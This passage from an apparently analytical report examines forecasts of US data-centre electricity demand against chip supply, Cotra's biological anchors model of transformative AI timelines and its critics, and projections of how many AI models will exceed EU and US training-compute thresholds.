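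2. Estimate how much power a data centre needs for each AI chip, including the other equipment and the cooling.
3. Divide the growth by the power per chip. The forecasts require about 35 million chips, or 5.8 million a year.
4. Estimate the world's production. It starts at 3.85 million chips in 2023 and grows by an average of 10.7 percent a year, to 7.9 million in 2030.

Starting from the 700-watt rating of an Nvidia H100 reproduces the consultancy's figure for power per chip in 2025:

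| Included | Calculation | Watts per chip |
|---|---|---|
| The chip in 2023 | Rated power | 700 |
| The chip in 2025 | 3.04% more each year | 743 |
| Storage, networking and other computing equipment | 743 ÷ 0.59 | 1,260 |
| Cooling and electrical losses | 1,260 × 1.2 | 1,512 |

The figure rises to about 1,750 watts by 2030. On these assumptions, all the AI chips made worldwide from 2025 to 2030 would need 63 GW. Meeting the American forecasts would therefore take 90 percent of those chips, although the United States accounted for slightly less than half of chip demand at the time. London Economics International concluded that developers could not build everything in the forecasts.

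Estimates based on counting chips depend on how much power is added for everything around the chips. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's rated power by 2.5 to include this overhead, and estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 need about 30 GW. London Economics International's multiplier of about 2.0 would give 24 GW for the same chips. A higher multiplier makes the utilities' forecasts look more plausible, because fewer chips are needed to use the power they expect. With Epoch AI's multiplier, the American share of chips would fall from 90 to about 74 percent.

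Growth in chip production matters more. Keeping the consultancy's other assumptions but changing the growth rate after 2025 gives these results:

| Growth in chip production | World supply, 2025–2030 | Share needed for the US forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 7.6–10% a year (London Economics International) | 63 GW | 90% |
| 20% a year | 84 GW | 68% |
| 30% a year | 108 GW | 53% |

London Economics International thought its growth rates were generous because they were above the semiconductor industry's 6.1 percent average over the previous decade. But AI chips are only part of that industry, and manufacturers can make more of them by making less of something else. The consultancy's starting point was also too low. It estimated that the whole world produced about 4.6 million AI chips in 2024, counting only those from Nvidia, AMD and Intel. Smith and colleagues use data from the market research firm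 IDC showing that just over 7 million went to American data centres that year. About 27 percent of these were custom chips, mainly Google's and Meta's. Some of the custom chips probably went abroad, but the other 5.1 million chips already exceed the consultancy's world total.

Counting chips is also difficult because a new chip can contain more silicon and draw more power than an old one. IDC therefore forecasts future high-end chips as equivalents of one model, the Nvidia B300, based on the amount of silicon. Growth in computing power isn't a direct measure of growth in power use either. Epoch AI found that shipments of Google's chips from the supplier Broadcom rose about 65 percent in a single quarter of 2026, while their computing power doubled.

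Wilson and colleagues made a similar check in November 2025. They compared the 90 GW of data-centre growth that utilities forecast with a 65 GW forecast based on chip shipments, and with about 60 GW of projects that the data company Cleanview expected to open before 2029. They concluded that the utilities' forecast was probably about 25 GW too high. However, the chip forecast came from the investment bank TD Cowen in mid-2024, more than a year before the forecasts it was used to test, and an estimate of the total is only a useful constraint if someone keeps it up to date.

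### More chips than places to put them

In July 2026 BloombergNEF made its own comparison and found the opposite problem, that counting projects gave a lower figure than counting chips. Forecast chip sales would support 325 GW of new data centres worldwide between 2023 and 2033 if nothing else held them back. That is around 30 GW a year, about three times the rate in London Economics International's calculation. The United States would have 207 GW of the total, 63 GW more than BloombergNEF's forecast based on American projects. The real gap is larger, because the chip figure covers only AI servers.

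BloombergNEF attributes the gap to a shortage of power. It estimates that the American grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new data centres in a year. At that rate, the grid would connect 100 GW in the ten years to 2035, but the project forecast requires capacity to grow by about 147 GW, from 47 GW to 194 GW. Developers would have to supply most of the difference by building gas power stations beside the data centres. They have announced 124 GW of these, but only 56 percent of that capacity has a target date.

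If power is the binding constraint, chip production is a poor guide to American electricity demand, because companies could install more of the chips abroad, replace old chips sooner or buy fewer. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that BloombergNEF expects the United States to have 64 percent of the world's AI chips in 2033, measured by power. Each five-point fall in that share would move about 16 GW of the 325 GW to other countries.

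The two checks are only a year apart, and it is reasonable for both to look for a limit. London Economics International underestimated a limit that was growing quickly. BloombergNEF's check is safer in one respect, because it uses its chip forecast as an upper bound and keeps the project forecast as its main estimate. But the chip forecast depends on future sales, so it could be too high if the spending boom ends.

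### How utilities and grid operators have responded

Utilities know that their lists of requests contain duplicates, and some count only those backed by financial commitments. American Electric Power, which supplies parts of several states, had 190 GW of requests in its queue in October 2025, five times the size of its existing system. Its forecast relied on signed commitments for 24 GW by 2030, of which 18 GW was for data centres, according to S&P Global (2025). Such a forecast should include few projects that will never be built, but it will probably be too low for later years, because many future customers haven't signed anything.

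Some utilities have made it more expensive for data centres to request more power than they need. In Ohio, American Electric Power can charge a data centre for up to 85 percent of the capacity in its contract even if it uses less. An Indiana utility charges for at least 80 percent and requires a contract of 12 years or more. Georgia Power instead adjusts its forecast for the chance that a customer will choose another utility, fail to finish its project or use less power than it requested.

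PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, has a harder problem because it combines many utilities' forecasts. Public-interest groups told the federal regulator that PJM could not check whether a project in one utility's area was also on another's list. A PJM manager has said that companies propose the same data centres in different places. Even so, in late 2025 PJM was considering changes that could add up to 27 GW to its forecast for 2030.

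### The 2026 forecasts and demand so far

The Berkeley Lab study is the closest current equivalent to Masanet's. Smith and colleagues count the servers that manufacturers have shipped and expect to ship, multiply each type by its average power, and add storage, networking and cooling. They forecast that American data centres will use 649 TWh in 2030, with a range of 521 to 843 TWh. The central figure is 11.8 percent of the country's electricity. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, puts that share at 9 to 17 percent in *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), using data on operating, unfinished and announced sites. It has raised its range by 60 percent since its earlier scenarios.

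A data centre rarely uses all the power it has asked for, so these forecasts are not directly comparable with connection requests. Using 649 TWh in a year means drawing an average of 74 GW. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centres use about half of their connection capacity, partly because they need spare equipment, so they would need connections for 148 GW. BloombergNEF forecasts 118 GW of installed capacity for the same year but also expects data centres to use around 12 percent of American electricity. Figures of 74, 118 and 148 GW could therefore all describe roughly the same buildings, and some of the apparent exaggeration in a list of requests is spare capacity.

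How heavily the servers are used is the largest uncertainty in the Berkeley Lab forecast. A 10-kilowatt server that draws full power when busy and 20 percent of that when idle averages 8.4 kilowatts if it trains models 80 percent of the time. A server that answers users' questions might be busy only 20 percent of the time and average 3.6 kilowatts. Raising both the idle power and the busy time of these question-answering servers to 30 percent adds 133 TWh to the forecast for 2030, while cutting AI chip shipments by 15 percent removes only 71 TWh.

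An equipment count also depends on sales forecasts made by others. The International Energy Agency used a broadly similar method in early 2025 and forecast about 430 TWh for 2030, a third less than Berkeley Lab's figure. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to different assumptions about shipments. Berkeley Lab's own forecast has been steadier, with its new figure for 2028, 464 TWh, in the middle of the range it published in 2024.

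Official forecasts for the next year or so show much slower growth in total electricity use than the utilities' plans. The US Energy Information Administration expects growth of 2.2 percent in 2026 and 1.6 percent in 2027, according to Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026). In their 2025 filings, the utilities project that total use will rise from 4,335 TWh in 2025 to 5,591 TWh in 2030. If the official forecast is right about 2026 and 2027, use would have to grow about 7.5 percent a year from 2028 to 2030 to reach the utilities' figure. Electricity use last grew that fast in the 1960s, when air conditioning was spreading.

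The Energy Information Administration's electricity forecast may itself be too low for 2027. Berkeley Lab's figures imply that data centres will use about 70 TWh more that year, roughly the whole increase the agency expects for the country. Both could be right only if other electricity use hardly grew, but Walton (2026) reports in *Solar generation expected to grow 21% this year, 18% in 2027* that the agency also expects manufacturing to add to demand.

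Evidence on actual demand is mixed. Capacity at the end of 2025 was higher than BloombergNEF expected, but electricity use in 2024 was at the low end of Berkeley Lab's earlier range. In the summer of 2026, NERC, which oversees the grid's reliability, found no region at high risk of shortages. *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn’t Settled the Capacity Question* (Larson, 2026) reports that analysts expect demand from data centres to bring that risk back by 2030.

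### Local opposition to data centres

Local opposition can stop a project that has chips, money and electricity. London Economics International reported in 2025 that such opposition had already delayed or cancelled many data centres because residents objected to noise, water use and the effect on electricity bills. Local authorities may refuse permits for the same reasons.

A forecast based on chip production would not change after such a refusal, because the factories would still make the same number of chips. That may be right for the national total if the developer moves to the next county. But a single lost project could remove most of the growth the local utility had planned for, while another utility gains a customer it did not expect. These errors partly cancel in the national total, but each utility has to build for its own customers.

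The errors would no longer cancel out if opposition spread to most of the places with spare power. Developers would then have to wait, build their own power stations in more remote areas or go abroad, and the American total would fall.

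## The biological anchors forecast: a compute budget projected over decades

Most forecasts of data centres and their electricity use stop within ten years. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, projected compute to the end of the century. She wanted to estimate when someone could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her draft report, usually called Bio Anchors, gave a median date of 2050. Forecasters can't score that date yet, but they can already compare the growth rates behind it with several years of data.

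### Matching supply with need

The model in Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) compares the compute a developer can afford with the compute that transformative AI would need. Epoch AI describes this as treating compute as a key bottleneck for AI progress. The model has five steps:

1. Project spending on the largest training run. Cotra assumed $1 billion in 2025 and about $100 billion in 2040. Later, spending would reach about 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP and grow only as fast as that economy.
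2. Divide by the price of compute, which falls by half every two and a half years.
3. Multiply by the gain from better algorithms. Cotra assumed that the compute needed for a given result halves every two to three and a half years, a gain of roughly 30 percent a year.
4. Estimate how much compute transformative AI would need with the algorithms of 2020, as a range of possibilities with a probability for each.
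5. For each year, work out the probability that the supply has reached the requirement.

The first three steps give a top-down forecast of effective compute, so nobody has to predict a particular product, laboratory or discovery.

### Estimating the requirement from biology

Nobody knew how much compute transformative AI would need, so Cotra used several comparisons with biology, the "anchors" of the title. One of the smallest is the amount of computing a human brain does while a person grows up. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a common rough estimate, thirty years comes to about 10²⁴ FLOP. Taken literally, this is too low, since training Grok 4 took 500 times as much and the model did not transform the economy. The largest anchor is all the computing that animals' nervous systems have done during evolution, most of it in tiny worms called nematodes. Another anchor uses the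 amount of information in the human genome.

The remaining anchors assume a neural network about as powerful as the brain. The cost of training it depends on how long it must work on each example before it can learn from the result:

*training compute = operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples*

Suppose the network performs 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and needs 10¹⁴ examples. If each example lasts a second, training takes 10²⁹ FLOP. If each lasts a day, it takes about 10³⁴, and if each lasts a year, about 3 × 10³⁶. Cotra made separate estimates for examples lasting seconds, weeks and years.

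Ajeya Cotra gave 90 percent of the weight to the anchors and kept 10 percent for the possibility that all of them were too low. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) describes the training compute needed for transformative AI as a trillion times what GPT-3 had used. OpenAI's GPT-3 had taken about 10²³ FLOP in 2020, so the requirement was around 10³⁵ FLOP.

The model's forecast varied widely with its assumptions. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, Cotra's best guess was an 18 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036, but her conservative assumptions gave 2 percent and her aggressive ones 45 percent. When Cotra posted the draft, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux".

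### How the growth rates turned out

Alexander compared Cotra's growth rates with later data from Epoch AI, relying on John Crox's 2025 report card for a similar model that Tom Davidson published in 2023. Spending and compute per dollar grew about as fast as forecast. Companies also lengthened their largest training runs each year, a trend neither model had included. The largest error was in algorithmic progress, which Cotra put at about 30 percent a year and Epoch AI at about 200 percent.

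Alexander gives 3.6 both as the yearly growth factor that Cotra and Davidson expected for effective compute and as the one that Epoch AI measured for compute alone, before any gain from algorithms. Both could be right, though the repetition looks like a mistake. The forecast included 1.3-fold growth from algorithms, which leaves 2.8-fold growth in compute, and longer training runs could account for the difference between that and the measured 3.6. Multiplying the measured 3.6 by 3 for algorithms gives, apart from rounding, the 10.7-fold growth in effective compute that Alexander reports.

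Replacing one growth rate at a time shows how much each error mattered:

| Growth rates used | Compute | Algorithms | Effective compute | Years to grow a trillionfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both as forecast | 2.8× | 1.3× | 3.6× | 22 |
| Measured compute, forecast algorithms | 3.6× | 1.3× | 4.7× | 18 |
| Forecast compute, measured algorithms | 2.8× | 3.0× | 8.3× | 13 |
| Both as measured | 3.6× | 3.0× | 10.7× | 12 |

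Correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress removes nine of the 22 years, while correcting only the compute estimate removes four. Alexander concludes that "mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project".

However, 22 years of 3.6-fold annual growth from 2020 would end in 2042, eight years before Cotra's median of 2050. That forecast rate seems to fit only the first few years of her model. She expected somebody to spend at least $20 million on a training run by the end of 2020 and $1 billion in 2025, or growth of about 2.2-fold a year. With her rates for prices and algorithms, effective compute would then grow about 3.7-fold a year. If spending doubled only every two and a half years after 2025, effective compute would grow about 2.3-fold a year. With five years at 3.6-fold and the rest at 2.3-fold, the same total growth would take until about 2051.

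Cotra's late date therefore depended on a slowdown in spending as well as slow algorithmic progress. Hyperscaler capex shows no sign of slowing so far, though it pays for much more than the largest training run.

### One study of image recognition

For algorithmic progress, Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The best model of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. The requirement had halved about every 16 months, which is an efficiency gain of 68 percent a year.

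Cotra lowered this rate. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on a narrow task with a clear score, but that nobody could do that for transformative AI because it did not exist yet. Transformative AI might also require progress on several separate problems, such as vision and language. She said that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other major part of the model, and that readers might want to change her figure.

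Her adjustment explains only part of the error. At 68 percent a year, combined with her forecast for compute, a trillionfold increase would still take 18 years. The larger problem was the study's choice of task. According to Alexander, later research found that measured algorithmic progress can vary tenfold depending on the task's difficulty. Matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already made most of the simple improvements, while the most advanced models had much more room to improve.

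Over decades, an error in a growth rate does far more damage than an error in a starting value. In ten years, a threefold yearly gain compounds to about 4,300 times as much as a 1.3-fold gain. By contrast, if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, a tenfold error in the compute requirement moves the forecast date by less than two years. The biology, the strangest part of the model, therefore did less harm than a single growth rate. A large enough error in the biology still matters, since changing the length of each example from a second to a year moves the date by more than 13 years.

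Alexander thinks the extreme anchors roughly cancel out. If he keeps only the one he finds most plausible, a brain-sized network working on tasks that take hours to days, the model's estimates barely change. He isn't sure whether this is luck or a sign that the method is sound.

Critics noticed the weak input early. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model was mostly an elaborate way of assuming that chips would keep improving, and that Cotra had based her algorithm forecast on one paper about image recognition. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, later guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than she expected, though he had two more years of data. He also objected that she had used single values for the growth rates instead of ranges. With fixed rates, the model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as the median forecast of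 early 2026.

Even the measured rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain, because it depends on what counts as an algorithm. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that engineers have to work hard to keep faster chips busy as training runs grow. If they succeed, the chips run at the same fraction of their rated speed as before. The statistics then show more compute and no algorithmic progress, although the larger run would have been impossible without the engineers' work.

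The starting date is uncertain too. Cotra meant her compute requirement to describe the algorithms of 2020, but David Schneider-Joseph argued, in a comment that Alexander repeats in *Open Thread 422*, that most of the evidence had little to do with 2020. She estimated how far machines lag behind the brain by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, and these comparisons would have given a similar answer twenty years earlier or later. If algorithms improve by 30 percent a year, twenty years of progress reduce the requirement about 190-fold, which the model could accommodate. If they improve threefold a year, the reduction is more than three billionfold, so the starting date matters much more once the growth rate is corrected.

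### Recalculating the date

Davidson's version of the model includes a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Davidson and Epoch AI, in its GATE model, both kept Cotra's method of estimating the compute requirement. They then divided research into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute it would take to go from automating 20 percent of them to automating all of them.

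Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 once Crox replaces the old growth rates with Epoch AI's. But Crox also cut the compute requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, assuming that the models of 2024 could already automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks. The new growth rates alone move full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034, which is only about half of the shift.

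That assumption is hard to check. Crox considered anything from 1 to 10 percent plausible, based partly on tests in which AI systems and human researchers attempted the same tasks. This range at least draws on evidence from AI systems that did not exist when Cotra had to rely on biological comparisons, such as kidneys and leaves. But the recalculated date of 2030 is not simply what Cotra or Davidson would have predicted if they had known the growth rates.

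### Superforecasters on the same inputs

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its participants were 80 superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 experts. They answered each question separately, and three questions resembled inputs to Cotra's model. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, compared the superforecasters' median answers with Cotra's figures. The last column adds later estimates, mostly from Epoch AI:

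| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) | About $400 million (GPT-4.5) |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | About 2.5 years |
| Time for algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | About 8 months |
| Time for spending on the largest run to double after 2025 | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | Too early to tell |

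Cotra was closer on spending and prices, and the superforecasters were closer on algorithms. The superforecasters made their spending forecast two years after Cotra made hers, and for an earlier date, yet it was already too low by 2023.

Cotra started from what companies could afford. The largest technology companies held $50 billion to $100 billion in cash and had market values of around $1 trillion, so they could easily afford a $1 billion training run. Many superforecasters instead started from the cost of recent runs, which some believed had been stable at about $10 million, and added a modest multiplier. They also expected cost-cutting and a shortage of training data to hold spending down. Cotra's approach worked better here because companies were about to spend a much larger share of what they had.

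The comparisons for prices and algorithms are less fair. The tournament asked for the retail price of a widely used chip, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large buyers get. The tournament's question about algorithms covered only image recognition, the task in Hernandez and Brown's study. The superforecasters' estimate of 1.6 years is close to the 16 months in that study, so they may have come closer than Cotra mainly because they had no reason to adjust the study's figure for transformative AI.

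Cotra's forecast was accurate partly by luck, because she overestimated both the spending and the price of compute, and the two errors nearly canceled. In 2022 she corrected her price forecast, which had made compute look roughly 6 to 14 times too expensive because it assumed an older chip, ordinary rental prices and less efficient use of the hardware. Her original figures imply a largest training run of about 3 × 10²⁶ to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, and Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶. With the corrected price and the same $1 billion, the forecast becomes 3.8 × 10²⁷, nearly eight times as much as Grok 4.

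When Hadshar put the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090. Their forecast of slow growth in spending made the biggest difference. Their inputs gave a 35 percent chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when asked directly, their median estimate was 3.75 percent. The tournament defined transformative AI as growth of more than 15 percent in the world economy in a single year, and the superforecasters may have doubted that enough compute would produce it.

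The superforecasters gave such growth a 3 percent chance by 2100 but a 3.75 percent chance by 2070. The two figures can't both be right, because any such growth by 2070 would also count by 2100, although not everyone answered both questions. When forecasters answer questions one at a time, nobody has to make the answers agree.

### A date or a limit?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI and expected advanced AI sooner than Cotra did, argued that no estimate of this kind could predict when a breakthrough would come. In a similar calculation in 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated when a supercomputer would match the brain and predicted human-level AI between 2010 and 2020. Yudkowsky said that neither Moravec nor Cotra knew what result a given amount of compute would produce. He wrote that the first successful design might work so differently that Cotra's figures for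 parameters and training examples would be "wildly inapplicable".

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy replied in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the model was still useful as a soft upper limit on when transformative AI will arrive. If a crude method that needs enormous amounts of compute will become affordable in 2050, somebody will probably have built transformative AI by then, either with that method or with a cheaper one, and a new kind of AI would only make it arrive sooner.

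Limits on chip supply determine the earliest year a training run of a given size could happen. Karnofsky's argument instead gives a year by which transformative AI should have arrived, but only if the crude method works at all. Yudkowsky doubted that it would, because he suspected that a system like GPT-3, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. The evidence since then favors Karnofsky, because much larger models of the same general kind have kept improving.

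However, in passages that Karnofsky quotes in his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Cotra treats 2050 as a rough central estimate, not an upper limit. She expected the model to be too optimistic about the next few years, when a lack of data, testing or regulatory approval could cause delays even if compute was affordable. She expected it to be too pessimistic about later decades, because someone would probably have found another way to build transformative AI. If transformative AI arrives in 2032, the 2050 estimate will have been 18 years too late as a central estimate, though correct as an upper limit.

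As an upper limit, 2050 was informative for people who thought such AI was centuries away or impossible, but much less useful for someone choosing between plans for 2030 and 2045. Karnofsky acknowledged that people who expected AI soon for unrelated reasons would find no reason in the report to change their minds. His own median was about 2060, while several people he knew had read the same report and estimated 15 years or less.

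Yudkowsky also cited Platt's law, a half-serious rule that people always predict human-level AI about thirty years ahead, and Cotra's median was exactly thirty years away. Yudkowsky suspected that a model with so many loosely known inputs could be adjusted, perhaps unconsciously, until it gave a respectable answer. Karnofsky replied that past forecasts fit the rule poorly, and that "a few decades" had been a reasonable prediction for some time anyway. Alexander doubts that Cotra had much freedom in choosing a rate of algorithmic progress, since hardly any studies existed. But when she moved her median to 2040 in 2022, the main changes did not include faster algorithmic progress, so the model could produce an earlier date in other ways.

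Alexander's largely favorable verdict has also drawn objections. If five rough guesses are each wrong by about a factor of two in a random direction, their product will typically be wrong by less than a factor of five, but this calculation fails if nobody knows how wrong one of the guesses might be. Critics argue that averaging several anchors does not solve this, because a method that treats the computation done by nematodes as evidence about AI may be unreliable for the other anchors as well. The extreme anchors may cancel out in the average without making the middle ones any more believable.

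The two sides also disagree about whether the breakthrough Yudkowsky expected has already happened. Since 2024, developers have improved their models partly by letting them use more compute while answering, so capabilities have grown faster than one would expect from training compute alone. Alexander considers this a small deviation from a mostly smooth trend, while his critics see it as the kind of change that Cotra's method could not predict. These models are still large neural networks that needed enormous training runs, so they are closer to what Cotra described than to an entirely new kind of AI.

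Yudkowsky looks closer than Cotra on the date of transformative AI. Karnofsky took him to expect it between 2025 and 2040, and many forecasters now agree with that range. Yudkowsky had argued that it would come early either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because researchers found something better, and so far the first seems to be happening. But he gave no growth rates that others could test, so his forecast is little help in estimating next year's compute. Cotra's forecast does help with that, once its rate of algorithmic progress is replaced.

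## How many models will cross a legal compute threshold

Cotra's model estimates when somebody could afford a training run of a given size. European Union regulators need to know how many models will exceed a set amount of training compute, because EU law imposes extra duties on the companies that make them. This threshold is low by current standards. In 2025, two research teams tried to forecast how many models would cross it, or a threshold ten times higher.

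### The thresholds in law

Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4 took about twice that in 2023. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), the law treats such a model as a possible systemic risk, so its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Providers can contest the presumption (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

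These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), the unit that evaluates models has 36 staff. The number of models therefore greatly affects how closely the unit can examine each one.

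The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher one to spare their own companies. The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission had not committed to a change, even though tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the following months.

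In January 2025, the Biden administration issued an export rule, the AI Diffusion Framework, with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply. California used the same figure in a law on advanced AI passed that September.

### Dividing a total among models

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the number of models above each threshold from the top down. Their method has five steps:

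1. Project the total compute used for AI. Training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models grew 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023, while the AI 2027 forecast has total use growing 3.4-fold. Kumar and Manning give the lower rate three times as much weight, which makes 4.1-fold.
2. Assign 40 percent of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to serving users, experiments and other work.
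3. Choose the largest model's share of the year's training compute, between 5 and 50 percent. GPT-3 took 46 percent in 2020, and the largest model of 2024 took about 10 percent.
4. Divide the training compute among size bands, each covering a factor of ten.
5. Draw models at random from each band until they use up its compute, then count the models above the threshold.

They run this 1,000 times with different growth rates, shares and divisions, and report the median and a 90 percent range.

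The fourth step relies on a pattern in the database. If the year's largest model took *M* FLOP to train, the fraction of training compute that went to models trained with *m* FLOP or less was roughly (*m*/*M*)ᵏ, with *k* between 0.9 and 1.1. When *k* is 1, models up to a tenth of the largest one's size receive a tenth of the compute, and larger models receive the rest.

In 2023 the models in the database took 1.35 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total. The largest, Gemini Ultra, took 5 × 10²⁵, or 37 percent. Dividing the compute in each band by the size of a typical model there (the geometric mean of the band's limits) gives a rough number of models:

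| Model size (FLOP) | Share of compute | Compute (FLOP) | Typical model (FLOP) | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²⁵ | 90% | 1.22 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 8 |
| 5 × 10²³ to 5 × 10²⁴ | 8.6% | 1.16 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 7 |
| 5 × 10²² to 5 × 10²³ | 1.0% | 1.36 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²³ | 9 |

Each band has about a tenth of the compute of the one above it, but its models are also a tenth of the size, so every band contains roughly the same number of models. As the largest models grow, more bands lie above a fixed threshold, so the number of new models that cross it rises every year.

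### The forecasts to 2028

The forecasts count every model released by the end of each year, including models that companies have since retired. The 90 percent ranges are in brackets:

| End of year | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Kumar and Manning also tested the model on 2020 to 2023, using thresholds of 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. All 12 actual counts were within the 90 percent ranges. For 2023, the median forecasts were 54, 22 and 4, and the actual counts were 54, 19 and 4. The test was easy, although they call it considerable evidence that the ranges for later years will hold. Four of the actual counts were zero, and the model had been fitted to data from 2017 to 2023, which includes the test years. The test is decent evidence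 that the method divides a known amount of compute correctly, but it doesn't show that anyone could have forecast that amount.

The figures for 2028 are probably too low as a count of all models, because the database includes only notable ones, such as those that many people use or cite. Nearly every model close to the largest in compute is notable, but many smaller ones are not. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reported at least 324 models above 10²³ FLOP in May 2025, of which only 156 were notable. By 2028, a model of 10²⁵ FLOP may use a thousandth of the compute of the largest model, about the same ratio as for a model of 10²³ FLOP in 2025, so many models of that size may not be notable either.

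### Which assumptions matter most

Kumar and Manning started from the total because they expected it to be a strong constraint and fairly simple to forecast. Its division among model sizes had also followed a steady trend. They could instead have fitted a standard statistical distribution to the sizes of past models and extrapolated it, but they could not tell which distribution, if any, fitted well.

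There is another reason why the method might work, which is that errors in the total do little harm. When *k* is 1, a short formula approximates the simulation:

*new models above the threshold in a year = ln(M ÷ threshold) ÷ s*

Here *s* is the largest model's share of training compute and ln is the natural logarithm. For 2023 the formula gives ln(5) ÷ 0.37, or 4.3 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and the database has four. For 2026, if the largest model takes 10²⁷ FLOP and has a 16 percent share (the middle of the assumed range on a logarithmic scale), the formula gives 29 new models, close to the 32 in the forecast.

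If the total for 2026 were twice as large and the largest model's share stayed at 16 percent, the number of new models would rise only from 29 to 33. If the total stayed the same but the share fell to 8 percent, the number of new models would rise to 49. The share therefore matters far more, and it is harder to predict. It ranged from 10 to 46 percent between 2020 and 2024 and depends on how many companies decide to compete at the largest scale.

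The simulation gives similar results when Kumar and Manning change one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|
| Main forecast | 165 (103–306) |
| Compute grows about 3.7-fold a year | 150 (88–268) |
| Compute grows about 4.9-fold a year | 195 (115–363) |
| All shares from 5 to 50 percent equally likely for the largest model | 137 (88–287) |
| 70 to 90 percent of compute trains released models | 221 (132–380) |
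| Smaller models get more of the compute (*k* of 0.5 to 0.7) | 359 (205–637) |

If total compute grows 4.9-fold a year instead of 3.7-fold, it is three times as large after four years, but the number of models above the threshold is only 30 percent higher. Changing how compute is divided among models of different sizes more than doubles that number. The assumption that 40 percent of compute goes to released models is also doubtful, but an error in that share affects the count in the same way as an error in total compute.

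### Starting from the number of models

Epoch AI published its own forecast five weeks later and worked in nearly the opposite direction. It projected the size of the largest training run from hardware cost, performance per dollar and run length, which together gave growth of 4.6-fold a year. It separately extrapolated the number of notable models released each year, which had grown 18 percent a year since 2010 and would reach 162 in 2030. It then assigned each model a size based on how past models had compared with the largest of their time.

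This method doesn't limit the compute that all the models use together, so Epoch AI checked the total afterwards. In the first version, training the models of 2030 would have taken an implausible amount of electricity, so Epoch AI lowered its figure for the cost of the largest cluster in 2030 from about $300 billion to $200 billion. In the final version, training takes around 50 gigawatts, half of the power capacity Epoch AI expected all AI data centres to have.

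The two forecasts of models above 10²⁶ FLOP start close together and then diverge:

| Date | Kumar and Manning | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 7 | 10 |
| End of 2026 | 24 | 30 |
| End of 2027 | 47 | 80 |

Epoch AI's cautious scenario projects about 10 models above the threshold at the end of 2026, and its aggressive scenario projects about 80. The cautious scenario assumes that only one or two developers keep paying for the largest training runs. The early agreement is weak evidence that either forecast is right, because both teams used the same database.

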